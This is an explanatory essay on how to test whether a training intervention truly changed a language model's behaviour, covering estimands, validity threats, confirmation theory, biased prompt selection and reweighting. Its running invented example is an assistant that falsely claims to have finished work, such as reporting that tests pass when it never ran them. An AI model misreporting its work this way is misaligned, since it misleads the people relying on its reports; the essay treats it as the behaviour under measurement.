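# Testing whether a training intervention changed a model's behaviour: how to avoid false confirmation

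## What does it mean to say that training caused a change in behaviour?

A training intervention is a deliberate change to how a developer trains a language model, such as adding documents to the training data or rewarding different answers. Developers usually report the result as a change in behaviour, for example that the new model flatters users less or refuses more dangerous requests. This is a causal claim because it compares the model with the one that would have existed without the intervention, which often nobody has built. Test results can also agree with the claim just because the test prompts came from situations where it was most likely to hold. To design a test that could show the claim is false, testers first need to state it exactly, which requires some background on how training works and how behaviour is measured.

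### Training and measurement

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. It happens in stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning,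 it produces its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than one per cent of the pretraining text.

Each training stage starts from the parameters the previous stage produced. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2, fine-tuning starts from the endpoint of midtraining, preference tuning from the final fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning from the final preference-tuned model. Later stages may therefore strengthen or erase the effect of a midtraining intervention before the model reaches users, so anyone who claims an effect has to say at what point in training they measured it. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes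 that "midtraining" has no standard definition and adopts a broad one, any phase between pretraining and post-training. A developer who says only that some documents were added "during midtraining" has therefore left out how many there were and what other data surrounded them.

To measure a behaviour, a tester prompts the model and passes its response to a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model. The grader labels whether the response shows the behaviour. Because the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same prompt can produce a truthful response on one attempt and a false one on the next, so testers sample many responses and report the share that show the behaviour.

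The rate depends on the grader. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gives an example from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under expert labels, but GPT-4o ranks first under labels from the model GPT-4o-mini. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control logic around the model, so a tester comparing two ways of training has to keep the scaffold the same for both.

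In an invented example, a company sells an assistant that writes code and handles office tasks, but sometimes claims to have finished work it has not done, such as reporting that all the tests pass when it never ran them. The company adds a round of supervised fine-tuning on several thousand conversations in which an assistant says plainly what it did and what it left undone. It then announces that this honesty fine-tuning lowers the false-completion rate, the share of responses that claim unfinished work is finished. A second language model grades each response against a log of what the assistant did.

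### The effect, and the population it needs

Statisticians describe causal effects in terms of potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each of the available choices. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply this language to everyday development decisions, such as the mixture of training data, and write the effect of choosing a over a′ as the expected value of Y(a) − Y(a′). König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a version made for training. They call everything controllable about training the recipe, ψ: the architecture, the data, the optimiser and so on. A treatment a is a change to the recipe. The outcome is y(a) with the treatment and y(∅) without it, and the recipe-specific treatment effect is

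τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

that is, the expected outcome with the intervention minus the expected outcome without it, for a stated recipe. In the honesty case y is the false-completion rate, and a negative τ means that the fine-tuning lowered it. The ψ is more than decoration. The same conversations might do something different to another base model, or to the same one if they came before reinforcement learning instead of after it.

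In the definition, König and colleagues count the random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting parameters and the order of its data, as part of the recipe. Read strictly, the expectation then averages only over variation that nobody controls. Their ideal experiment, though, compares the average of many models trained with the treatment to the average of many trained without it. A claim about a training method needs this wider reading, in which the expectation also averages over seeds while the rest of the recipe stays fixed.

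In medicine, researchers cannot observe both potential outcomes for one patient, because the patient either takes the drug or goes without it. Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, points out that a researcher can build two versions of one system, identical except for the method in question, and can reasonably assume that neither the date of training nor the existence of the other version affects the result. But repeating the full training is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs to produce their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at an estimated cost of 2.75 million dollars. Ten full runs with an intervention and ten without would cost about 55 million dollars. Repeating only the fine-tuning costs far less, but the result then applies only to the one base model from which every run started.

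So far the outcome has been "the false-completion rate", as though that were a single number. It is a rate over some collection of prompts, and the definition of König and colleagues, which takes y as given, does not say which. The missing piece is the target population: all the situations about which somebody makes the claim, weighted by how much each counts. Write P(x) for the weight of situation x, and p with a subscript for the probability that a model shows the behaviour there, averaged over training runs. The effect becomes

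τ(P) = Σₓ P(x) · [pₐ(x) − p∅(x)]

Suppose that the company's assistant meets three kinds of work, with these invented rates:

| Kind of work | False-completion rate without the fine-tuning | With it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding tasks | 20% | 8% | −12 |
| Long written reports | 30% | 28% | −2 |
| Jobs blocked by a missing file or tool | 10% | 14% | +4 |

If the company weights the three by how often they occur, and the shares are 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the fine-tuning lowers the rate by 8.4 points. With equal weights, it lowers the rate by 3.3 points. A customer who runs the assistant unattended, mostly on jobs where something turns out to be missing, might have shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, and there the same fine-tuning raises the rate by 0.6 points. Each figure is correct for its own population, so the size of the effect is undefined until somebody specifies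 the population. An evaluation set with a different mix of the three estimates a different effect.

The choice of weights matters more in some comparisons than in others. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares language models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, under three weightings fixed in advance. The gap between the best two models was 0.0982 with all subjects equal, 0.1065 with subjects weighted by their number of questions and 0.1051 with extra weight on the sciences, and the ranking never changed. This is a mild case, and it involves finished models rather than an intervention. To tell mild cases from serious ones, Huang suggests calculating how much weight would have to move between kinds of task before the sign of a difference flips. For the company's own shares, 52.5 percentage points would have to move from short coding tasks to blocked jobs. If the fine-tuning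 had lowered the rate in every row, no reweighting could have reversed the sign, though the size of the difference would still depend on the weights. If the population includes work that the tester never tried, the formula has an empty row, which the tester can fill only by making an assumption.

In *What Is Your Estimand?*, the social scientists Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue that every quantitative study should define its target quantity without reference to any statistical model. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, a researcher's notebook on foreign aid, summarises their requirements as a hypothetical intervention, a quantity for each unit and a target population. Announcements about language models tend to specify the intervention but not the target population.

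### Three claims in one sentence

"Honesty fine-tuning reduced false completion claims" can mean that one particular fine-tuned model makes fewer such claims than the model it was compared with, that the fine-tuning procedure reliably produces this reduction, or that the reduction happens for the reason the company gives. People easily confuse these meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that two particular models behave differently. The tester needs only one model of each kind, and gives both the same prompts, drawn from the target population, with the same scaffold and grader. The tester also samples enough responses to rule out chance as the explanation. A customer choosing between two products needs to know only this, and the claim can be true even if the better model is ahead because of a lucky training seed.

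The claim that the procedure reliably lowers the rate also applies to models nobody has trained yet, so the evidence has to include several training runs with the intervention and several without it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then trained every copy for 50,000 more steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, to weaken the model's associations between gender and occupation. They measured the correlation between a model's bias for 60 occupations and the actual gender statistics of those occupations. On average it fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001 in a test that allowed for both the choice of seeds and the small number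 of occupations). The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the untreated copies and from 0.0 to 0.4 in the treated ones, so a researcher who compared one of each, from different seeds, could have concluded that the intervention increased the bias.

Wankmüller pointed out in 2022 that language processing researchers compare models and then draw conclusions about methods. A common significance test resamples the test questions, which accounts for the finite test set but treats the trained models as fixed, even though the same method would have made somewhat different predictions if trained on different data. She also distinguishes a method's effect within one complete pipeline (a "processing system") from its average effect across a population of pipelines. If L measures error on data point x and s is a pipeline, the average effect of method A over method B is Eₛ[Eₓ[L(A, s)] − Eₓ[L(B,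 s)]], which averages over data within each pipeline and then over pipelines. She compares generalising from one pipeline using A and a quite different one using B to treating one person, using a dissimilar person as the control and crediting the treatment with the whole difference. A company that says honesty fine-tuning works in general therefore has to specify two populations, one of prompts and one of training recipes. Wankmüller concedes that the population of pipelines is hard to define and suggests starting with a smaller one than the researcher cares about. That seems right, provided the researcher limits the claim to that smaller population.

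The company's explanation, that the rate fell because the assistant learned from the example conversations to report truthfully, needs separate evidence. Any further fine-tuning of that length might have had the same effect. The assistant might also now attempt less and admit it, which would lower the rate without making its reports on attempted work more reliable. To support its explanation, the company has to compare runs that differ only in the part of the training it credits, and then test cases where the rival explanations predict different results.

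The BERT experiment shows why this is hard. The treated copies were trained on text with swapped pronouns, but they also had 50,000 more steps of training. Sellam and colleagues trained another 25 models from scratch on the swapped text, for the same two million steps as the untreated ones. These averaged 0.192, which is evidence against the extra steps as the explanation. But these runs also hid 20 tokens per passage for the model to guess, while the original runs hid up to 80, so the evidence that the swapped pronouns caused the change is good but not quite conclusive.

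Some explanations concern what a model has come to aim at, and it may be impossible, even in principle, to tell from its behaviour whether they are correct. Frauen and colleagues note that two different reward functions can yield identical outputs during training but encourage very different behaviour once the inputs change.

### Four ways for the inference to fail

König and colleagues sort the threats to a causal claim about training into four types of validity, which they adapt from the social sciences.

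Statistical validity concerns whether a limited sample gives a reliable estimate. If the company trained one model with the honesty conversations and one without, and the rates were 14 and 17 per cent, repeating the training with different seeds might well reverse the order.

If the measured difference is real, internal validity is the question of whether the intervention caused it. A comparison lacks internal validity if the company compares this year's assistant, which has the fine-tuning, with last year's, which lacked it but also had an older base model. König and colleagues describe the same problem across the field, where newer model families reach a given benchmark score with less computing power. Better architectures might explain this, but so might changes in the training data, which developers have increasingly tailored to the benchmarks over the same years.

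A training effect can be real under one recipe without holding under another. External validity, as König and colleagues use the term, requires the effect under the tested recipe, τ(a, y; ψ′), to equal the effect under the recipe that matters, τ(a, y; ψ). For example, a company might run its experiment on a one-billion-parameter model but sell one a hundred times larger. Results from small models sometimes predict those from large models very well, especially for next-token prediction error during pretraining. But König and colleagues cite several studies in which such predictions held only while the composition of the training data stayed the same.

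Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome in the experiment are the ones in the claim. If the grader recognises "all tests pass" as a claim of completion but misses "everything should be in order now", the fine-tuning may have changed only the assistant's phrasing. Frauen and colleagues use the example of a grader biased towards long responses to show that, without unbiased human labels for comparison, grading more examples only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The treatment can also differ from the one in the claim. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model repeatedly on private documents as a stand-in for pretraining that needs less compute, although a model typically sees a text only once in pretraining. König and colleagues argue that these researchers therefore overestimate how much a pretrained model leaks.

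König and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the original outcome measures the right concept. That question matters to the company because an assistant could stop claiming to have finished work it hasn't, yet still invent sources, and "honesty" would then be too broad a term for what had improved. They also don't give the choice of prompts its own category. They treat a small subset of a benchmark, used in place of the whole, as a substitute outcome and therefore as a matter of construct validity. Someone who thinks of prompts as a population, as in the formula with P(x), would more naturally call a mismatch a failure of external validity. In either case, the tester has estimated the effect for one set of situations and reported it for another.

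## How can new test data seem to confirm a false claim?

Suppose a customer doubts the company's announcement about honesty fine-tuning, and the company writes several hundred new prompts that did not appear in the training data. The false-completion rate is lower on these prompts too. Whether this supports the announcement depends on how likely the same result would have been if the announcement were false. If the new prompts resemble the fine-tuning conversations, and the fine-tuning changed the assistant's behaviour only in such conversations, the rate would have fallen even though the announcement was false.

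### Comparing a claim with its rivals

Statisticians make this comparison by asking how probable the data are under each hypothesis. According to the Law of Likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1965, data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), the philosopher Deborah Mayo writes this condition as Pr(x; H₁) > Pr(x; H₀), where x is the data. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so it is greater than 1 when the data favour H₁ and exactly 1 when they favour neither hypothesis.

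There are at least three hypotheses about the honesty fine-tuning: it lowers the false-completion rate in all the assistant's work (the broad hypothesis), it lowers the rate only in conversations like those it was trained on (the narrow hypothesis), or it does nothing. The test succeeds if the rate on the new prompts falls by a statistically clear margin. Because those prompts resemble the training conversations, success has a probability of 0.95 under both the broad and the narrow hypothesis. If the fine-tuning does nothing, the probability is 0.05. The ratio between the broad and narrow hypotheses is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so success is not evidence for either one over the other.

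People misread such results partly because success does make the broad hypothesis more probable. Suppose the customer starts with a 50% probability that the fine-tuning does nothing, 37.5% that it has a narrow effect, and 12.5% that it has a broad one. To apply Bayes' theorem, the customer multiplies each starting probability by the probability of success under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

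| Hypothesis | Probability before the test | Probability of success | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Narrow effect | 37.5% | 0.95 | 71.25% |
| Broad effect | 12.5% | 0.95 | 23.75% |

The customer's confidence in a broad effect has nearly doubled, but only because the test has almost ruled out there being no effect. A narrow effect is still three times as probable as a broad one. Repeating the test with new prompts of the same kind would never raise the probability of a broad effect above 25 per cent.

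With the same numbers, such tests lose most of their value after the first success. Before the first test, the probability of success if the broad hypothesis is false is about 0.44, a weighted average over the two rivals. After one success, the narrow hypothesis is by far the more probable rival, so the average rises to about 0.89. The first success is therefore about 2.2 times as probable if the broad hypothesis is true as if it is false, but the second is only about 1.07 times as probable. A test on long tasks unlike the training conversations would be far more informative. If the probability of success on that test is 0.95 under the broad hypothesis and 0.05 under the other two, one success would raise the probability of the broad hypothesis from about 24 to about 86 per cent, and one failure would lower it to below 2 per cent.

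### Can an instance of a claim count against it?

A prompt on which the assistant improves may not support the claim even slightly, although it is an instance of what the company announced. *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* (Hempel, 1945) examines the principle that instances of a hypothesis confirm it, in a version Hempel credited to the philosopher Jean Nicod. By this principle, a black raven confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel added the equivalence condition, which says that whatever confirms a sentence also confirms any logically equivalent sentence. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "whatever is not black is not a raven", and a yellow cow is an instance of the second sentence. Together, the principle and the condition imply that a yellow cow confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel accepted this conclusion and thought it seemed absurd only because of a misleading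 intuition.

In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good argued that an observation that fits a claim can be evidence against it. He imagined that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. A bird picked at random from all the birds in our world turns out to be a black crow. The probability of this is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second, so the black crow is evidence, by a factor of about ten, that we live in the second world, where not all crows are black.

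How much a black crow supports the hypothesis depends on how somebody picked it. If they choose at random among crows only, the chance of a black one is 1 in the first world and 1,000/1,001 in the second, so the same black crow now supports the hypothesis, though by a factor of only 1.001. If they buy the crow from a dealer who sells only black birds, its colour is no evidence at all, because any crow from that dealer would have been black.

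Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that the principle concerns the sentence "c is a crow and is black" taken without any other information, whereas Good's evidence also includes the populations of both worlds and how the bird was picked. This is a fair defence of the principle. But Good's example is the better guide for testers of language models, because they always know something about where their prompts came from, and leaving that out discards evidence.

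### Testing where success is likely

In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people could collect any number of successes for a false hypothesis (*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down their own sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them. He told them after each set whether it fitted, and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

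Six of the 29 announced the correct rule at their first attempt. Another 22 began with a wrong one, most often that the numbers increase in intervals of two, and one student never announced a rule. A student who believes in intervals of two and tries 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" however many such sets they try, because they all fit the true rule too. Trying 6, 4, 2 does not help either, because the answer is "no" under both the student's hypothesis and the true rule. Only a set that fits the true rule but not the hypothesis, such as 2, 4, 7, can reveal the mistake.

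Wason compared each set with the reasons the student had given. Students who got the rule right first time tried an average of 1.79 sets that conflicted with their stated reasons for every set that agreed with them, compared with 0.24 for those who got it wrong. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule, 8.0 on average against 3.68. When Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in more than half of cases.

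Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the usual advice to look for cases that don't fit your hypothesis is often bad. They call a test positive if the hypothesis predicts that the case has the property of interest, and negative if it predicts that the case lacks it. In Wason's task, only negative tests can expose the students' mistake, because their hypothesis is narrower than the true rule. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a hypothesis of intervals of two would have been too wide, and only positive tests such as 1, 3, 5 could have exposed the mistake.

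For rare properties, Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are usually better. Let t be the share of cases with the property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out a group of about the right size, so that it also predicts the property in a share t of cases. Write z⁺ for the chance that a positive test proves the hypothesis wrong and z⁻ for the chance that a negative test does. Because the two groups are equal in size, the cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes are as numerous as those it wrongly leaves out:

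t · z⁺ = (1 − t) · z⁻, and therefore z⁺ / z⁻ = (1 − t) / t

For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, a positive test, which here means checking someone in the supposed risk group, is 99 times as likely to expose an error in the hypothesis as checking someone outside the group. It therefore makes more sense to look for healthy people in the supposed risk group than to search everyone else for the few who are ill. This result assumes that the supposed risk group is the same size as the group of people who are ill, and Wason's task violates the equivalent assumption.

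This defence of positive testing doesn't excuse the company. If it claims that the fine-tuning lowers the rate in all the assistant's work, every prompt is a positive test, including prompts for long agentic tasks. The hypothesis is too wide, so positive tests could expose it, provided some of them come from work where the effect is absent. The company has instead taken all its tests from the part of its claim that happens to be true. Klayman and Ha recommend testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether or not the hypothesis predicts the property there. For a claim of broad improvement, those cases are usually the ones least like the training data. (A claim that the fine-tuning works only in chat would call for the same tests, this time to find out whether it is too narrow.)

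### Selection, likelihood and severity

The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a two-inch mesh, catches nothing shorter than two inches and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than that. In such cases, the philosopher Elliott Sober takes the net into account when calculating the likelihoods. Every fish caught with that net will be at least two inches long whether or not the sea contains smaller ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

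The requirement of total evidence, a general principle that most philosophers accept, supports this treatment. Under this principle, people should take account of everything they know, often including how the evidence was collected. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, points out that philosophers disagree about how to include that information in a likelihood argument, and he argues against one natural way. The dispute concerns difficult cases, such as whether the physical constants of our universe are evidence of design when nobody could have observed constants that rule out life. The calculation is simpler when a company decides which prompts to write, because the company needs only the probability of the result under each hypothesis, given how it chose the prompts.

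Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, sets the minimal requirement that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if researchers keep it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), she uses this idea to define evidence. Data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test with those data. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, argue that the error probabilities of ordinary statistics, such as the chance that a test rejects a true hypothesis, matter because they help to ensure that researchers accept only hypotheses that have passed severe tests.

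The two approaches lead to the same conclusions about the company's new prompts. If the effect is narrow, the test had only a 5 per cent chance of failing and so showing that the broad claim was false. The broad claim has therefore passed a test with almost no severity, and its likelihood ratio against the narrow claim is 1. Both approaches support the more modest claim that the fine-tuning has some effect on conversations like those in training, because the test would have failed 95 per cent of the time if there were no effect.

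Mayo's account and the likelihood account differ on whether the rule for ending a test matters. Suppose the company runs its prompts in ten equal batches, checks the total after each batch and stops as soon as the difference passes the conventional 5 per cent threshold. If the fine-tuning did nothing, the company would still find such a difference, in one direction or the other, about 19 per cent of the time. For Mayo, this makes the test much less severe. On a likelihood account, it makes no difference to the evidence. The decision to stop depends only on results the company has already seen, so it changes the probability of those results by the same factor under every hypothesis, and the factor cancels in the likelihood ratio. Eddington's net does affect the evidence, because it changes the probability of the catch much more if small fish exist than if they don't.

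Mayo recounts in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) that when she raised the problem of stopping rules with Richard Royall, a statistician who defended the likelihood account, he replied, "But it's a law!" She also quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who noted that under the likelihood principle it doesn't matter whether anybody specified the hypothesis before seeing the data. Her opponents accept these consequences. Mayo (2025) quotes their objection that, given the likelihood principle, Karl Popper, Mayo and others are mistaken to think that severity should enter into inference. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, summarises the severe testers' criticism that Bayesians, whom they regard as close relatives of the likelihoodists, do not explain where researchers went wrong when their results failed to replicate.

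Another difference is that a likelihood ratio always compares one hypothesis with another, and both can be false. If the rate falls by 8 points on the new prompts, the data support the hypothesis that fine-tuning lowers the rate by 10 points everywhere far more than the hypothesis that it raises the rate by 10 points everywhere. The first hypothesis could still be false, and the comparison can't reveal this if it leaves out the possibility that the effect is narrow. A tester who prefers likelihoods therefore has to include the strongest rival explanation, and a tester who prefers severity has to ask whether the test would have failed if that rival were true. Choosing the prompts takes much the same work under either approach.

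### How far off the estimate will be

So far the question has been whether a result supports a claim. When the claim concerns an average effect, the same problem has an exact size. Write δ(x) for the effect in situation x, which is the difference pₐ(x) − p∅(x) in the false-completion rate. P(x) is again the share of that situation in the target population, and Q(x) is its share in the evaluation set. The sampling weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) measures how over-represented a situation is. A weight of 4 means that it is four times as common in the evaluation set as in the target population. If every situation in the evaluation set also occurs in the target population, the weights average 1 over that population, and

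τ(Q) − τ(P) = Σₓ P(x) · [w(x) − 1] · δ(x) = Covₚ(w, δ)

The left-hand side is the average effect in the evaluation set minus the average effect in the target population. The right-hand side is the covariance, over the target population, between the sampling weight and the effect. This covariance is negative if effects tend to be lower (here, better) in situations that the evaluation set over-represents, and positive if they tend to be higher.

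In the honesty example, the assistant's work falls into three groups, based on how closely it resembles the training data: "near-training chat" (conversations much like the fine-tuning examples), "other chat" (all other conversations), and "agentic tasks" (long jobs with tools). All the figures are invented.

| Kind of work | Rate without the fine-tuning | Rate with it | Effect (points) | Share of target | Share of new set |
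|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-training chat | 22% | 12% | −10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Other chat | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Agentic tasks | 10% | 14% | +4 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the target population, the average effect is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 0, because the improvement in near-training chat and the deterioration in agentic tasks cancel out. In the new evaluation set, the average is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8 points. The weights w are 4, 2/3 and 0, so the average of w × δ over the target population is 0.2 × 4 × (−10) = −8. Subtracting the product of the averages of w and δ, 1 × 0, gives a covariance between them of −8, which accounts for the entire apparent improvement.

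The covariance between weight and effect equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. Here the correlation is −0.99, close to the worst possible, and the standard deviations are about 1.5 for the weights and about 5.3 points for the effects. The error would be zero if any of these three values were zero. An evaluation set with a very odd mix of prompts therefore gives the right answer if the fine-tuning has the same effect everywhere. Even with strong effect heterogeneity, meaning that the effect varies a great deal between situations, the set can still give the right answer if its over-representation of situations is unrelated to the size of the effect in them.

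In practice the two are likely to be related, because people who write test prompts for an intervention often have its training examples in mind, and the effect is likely to be strongest near those examples. Choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them adds another problem, since some of those failures were chance. The error can also go the other way. A critic who tested mostly agentic tasks, with shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, would find that the fine-tuning raised the rate by 2.2 points.

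The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so adding more does not remove the error. With 1,000 responses from each model on prompts in the new set's proportions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11.2 to −4.8 points. With 100,000 from each, it runs from about −8.3 to −7.7. Both intervals exclude the true average of 0, and the larger sample makes the false result look more certain. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts and in these two models' responses, but not for the new set having the wrong proportions. The company can truthfully say that the assistant never saw any of these prompts in training, but the estimate is still wrong by 8 points.

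### Correcting the mix

The best time to deal with this is before writing the prompts, by planning a stratified sample. The tester divides the target population into kinds of work, called strata, and decides how many prompts to draw from each. With 1,000 prompts in the target proportions, the tester would draw 200 from near-training chat, 300 from other chat and 500 from agentic tasks, and the 95 per cent interval for the overall effect would be about ±2.9 points. Drawing equal numbers from each stratum and weighting the results by the target shares would widen that interval slightly, to about ±3.1 points, but would narrow the interval for near-training chat from about ±7.3 to ±5.7 points. Reporting each stratum separately also shows that effects in different strata cancel out, whereas an average of zero on its own would make it look as though the fine-tuning had done nothing.

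If the prompts already exist, the tester can reweight the results. Suppose 1,000 prompts fall into three groups with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the unweighted average effect is −7.6 points. To recover the target average, the tester weights each result by v, its group's target share divided by that group's share in the evaluation set. The weights are 0.25, 3 and 5, and they give the correct target average of 0.

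The price is precision, because the estimate now depends heavily on 200 of the 1,000 prompts. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective sample size, the number of prompts in the right proportions that would yield about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σv)² / Σv² = 1,000² / 3,450 ≈ 290

The 800 near-training chat prompts contribute only 50 of the 3,450, and the 100 agentic prompts contribute 2,500. In this example, the interval widens from about ±2.9 to about ±5.3 points. Another thousand near-training chat prompts would hardly narrow it, but a few hundred more agentic prompts would narrow it considerably.

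Reweighting corrects only for differences between strata. Suppose that half the agentic work consists of short jobs and half of long ones, and that the fine-tuning has no effect on the short jobs but raises the rate by 8 points on the long ones. If all 100 agentic prompts in the evaluation set happen to be short, the reweighted estimate is −2 points, although the true average is still 0. The estimate is wrong because weight and effect still covary within the agentic stratum. To remove that covariance, the tester would have to divide the stratum by job length and test some long jobs.

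The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim study the general problem, which they call transportability: when can researchers use an effect they measured in one population to calculate the effect in another? In their method, researchers draw a diagram of what influences what, and mark the places where the two populations differ. The diagram then determines whether the calculation is possible from the data they have, and which formula to use. In the simplest case the formula is the reweighting above:

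τ(P) = Σ_z P(z) · τ_Q(z)

Here z is the kind of work, P(z) is its share of the target population, and τ_Q(z) is the effect the tester measured on prompts of that kind. The formula is valid only if z accounts for every difference between the two populations that changes the effect. In the honesty example, customers may give the assistant standing instructions to keep its reports short, which may weaken the fine-tuning's effect. If the tester ran every prompt without such instructions, weighting by kind of work would not correct for their absence. The tester would have to include the instructions in z and run some prompts with them.

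The tester also has to classify prompts by features that the fine-tuning cannot change. Reply length would be a poor choice, because the fine-tuning may have made replies longer, and the two models' "long" conversations would then be different kinds of work. The tester needs separate evidence for the shares P(z), because usage logs describe what customers did with the old assistant. Customers may give the new one more agentic work because they believe it has become more honest.

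### What can be said without data from part of the population

Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum that contains no prompts, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. The company's first evaluation set, with shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, has this problem. The tester can still bound the overall effect. Near-training chat contributes 0.2 × (−10) = −2 points and other chat contributes nothing. Suppose that logs of the old assistant show a false-completion rate of 10 per cent on agentic tasks, but nobody has tested the fine-tuned assistant on them. The fine-tuned assistant's rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the effect on these tasks could be between −10 and +90 points. Agentic tasks make up half the target population, so they contribute between −5 and +45 points, and the overall effect lies between −7 and +43 points.

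These bounds are wide, and without data from agentic tasks the tester can narrow them only by making an assumption about the effect on those tasks. If the fine-tuning could at most halve or double the agentic rate, the overall effect would lie between −4.5 and +3 points, so its direction would remain unknown. If the fine-tuning could not make agentic behaviour worse, the overall effect would lie between −7 and −2 points, and the company's claim of an average improvement would be correct. But the tester would then be assuming the direction of the effect for half the assistant's work, and in this example the assumption is false. The overall effect is an improvement only if the agentic rate rises by less than 4 points, so even a modest number of agentic prompts would be more useful than any number of additional chat prompts.

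## What happens when test prompts are chosen because a model failed on them?

Testers who want hard prompts often take them from a model's past failures. The company with the honesty fine-tuning could search its logs for jobs that the old assistant falsely claimed to have finished, give the same jobs to the new assistant, and count how many it reports truthfully. This test can make the new assistant look much better even if the fine-tuning did nothing, because the company chose the prompts based on how one of the two models behaved on them. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome.

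### Failures that disappear without any training

Suppose the company has 10,000 prompts that match the target population. Model A, the old assistant, makes a false claim half the time on 1,000 of them, its weak spot, and 2 per cent of the time on the other 9,000. The company samples one response to each prompt and keeps the prompts where the response contained a false claim. On average, it keeps 500 from the weak spot and 180 from the rest, or 680 in all.

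Suppose the company runs model A on these 680 prompts again without changing it. The model fails on about 250 of the weak-spot prompts and about 4 of the others, a failure rate of 37 per cent. The recorded rate for these prompts was 100 per cent, because the company kept only those the model had failed. The model therefore appears to have improved by 63 percentage points, even though it has not changed.

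This is regression to the mean. When something is selected for an extreme result, part of that result is due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The 180 prompts from outside the weak spot got into the set almost entirely by bad luck, and the weak-spot prompts also had a 50 per cent chance of passing. A stricter filter only partly solves the problem. If the company samples two responses and keeps only the prompts that fail both times, about 254 remain, nearly all from the weak spot, but model A fails on only 49 per cent of them when sampled a third time.

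The size of the false gain depends on how much a model's responses vary. If model A always behaved the same way on a given prompt, every selected prompt would fail again and there would be no false gain. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of bias in eight language models, three identical calls produced different yes-or-no outcomes in 20 of 320 cases, or 6.3 per cent. The figure for model A in the invented example would be about 12.8 per cent, so real models may sometimes be steadier. Wording adds further variation. When three equivalent wordings replaced the identical calls, the outcome changed in 10.5 per cent of the same cases on average. A tester who selects prompts based on one response to one wording therefore also selects wordings that happened to produce failures.

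The company can easily remove this error by discarding the responses it used for selection and drawing new ones from both models. But this does not help if the error came from chance variation in the training run.

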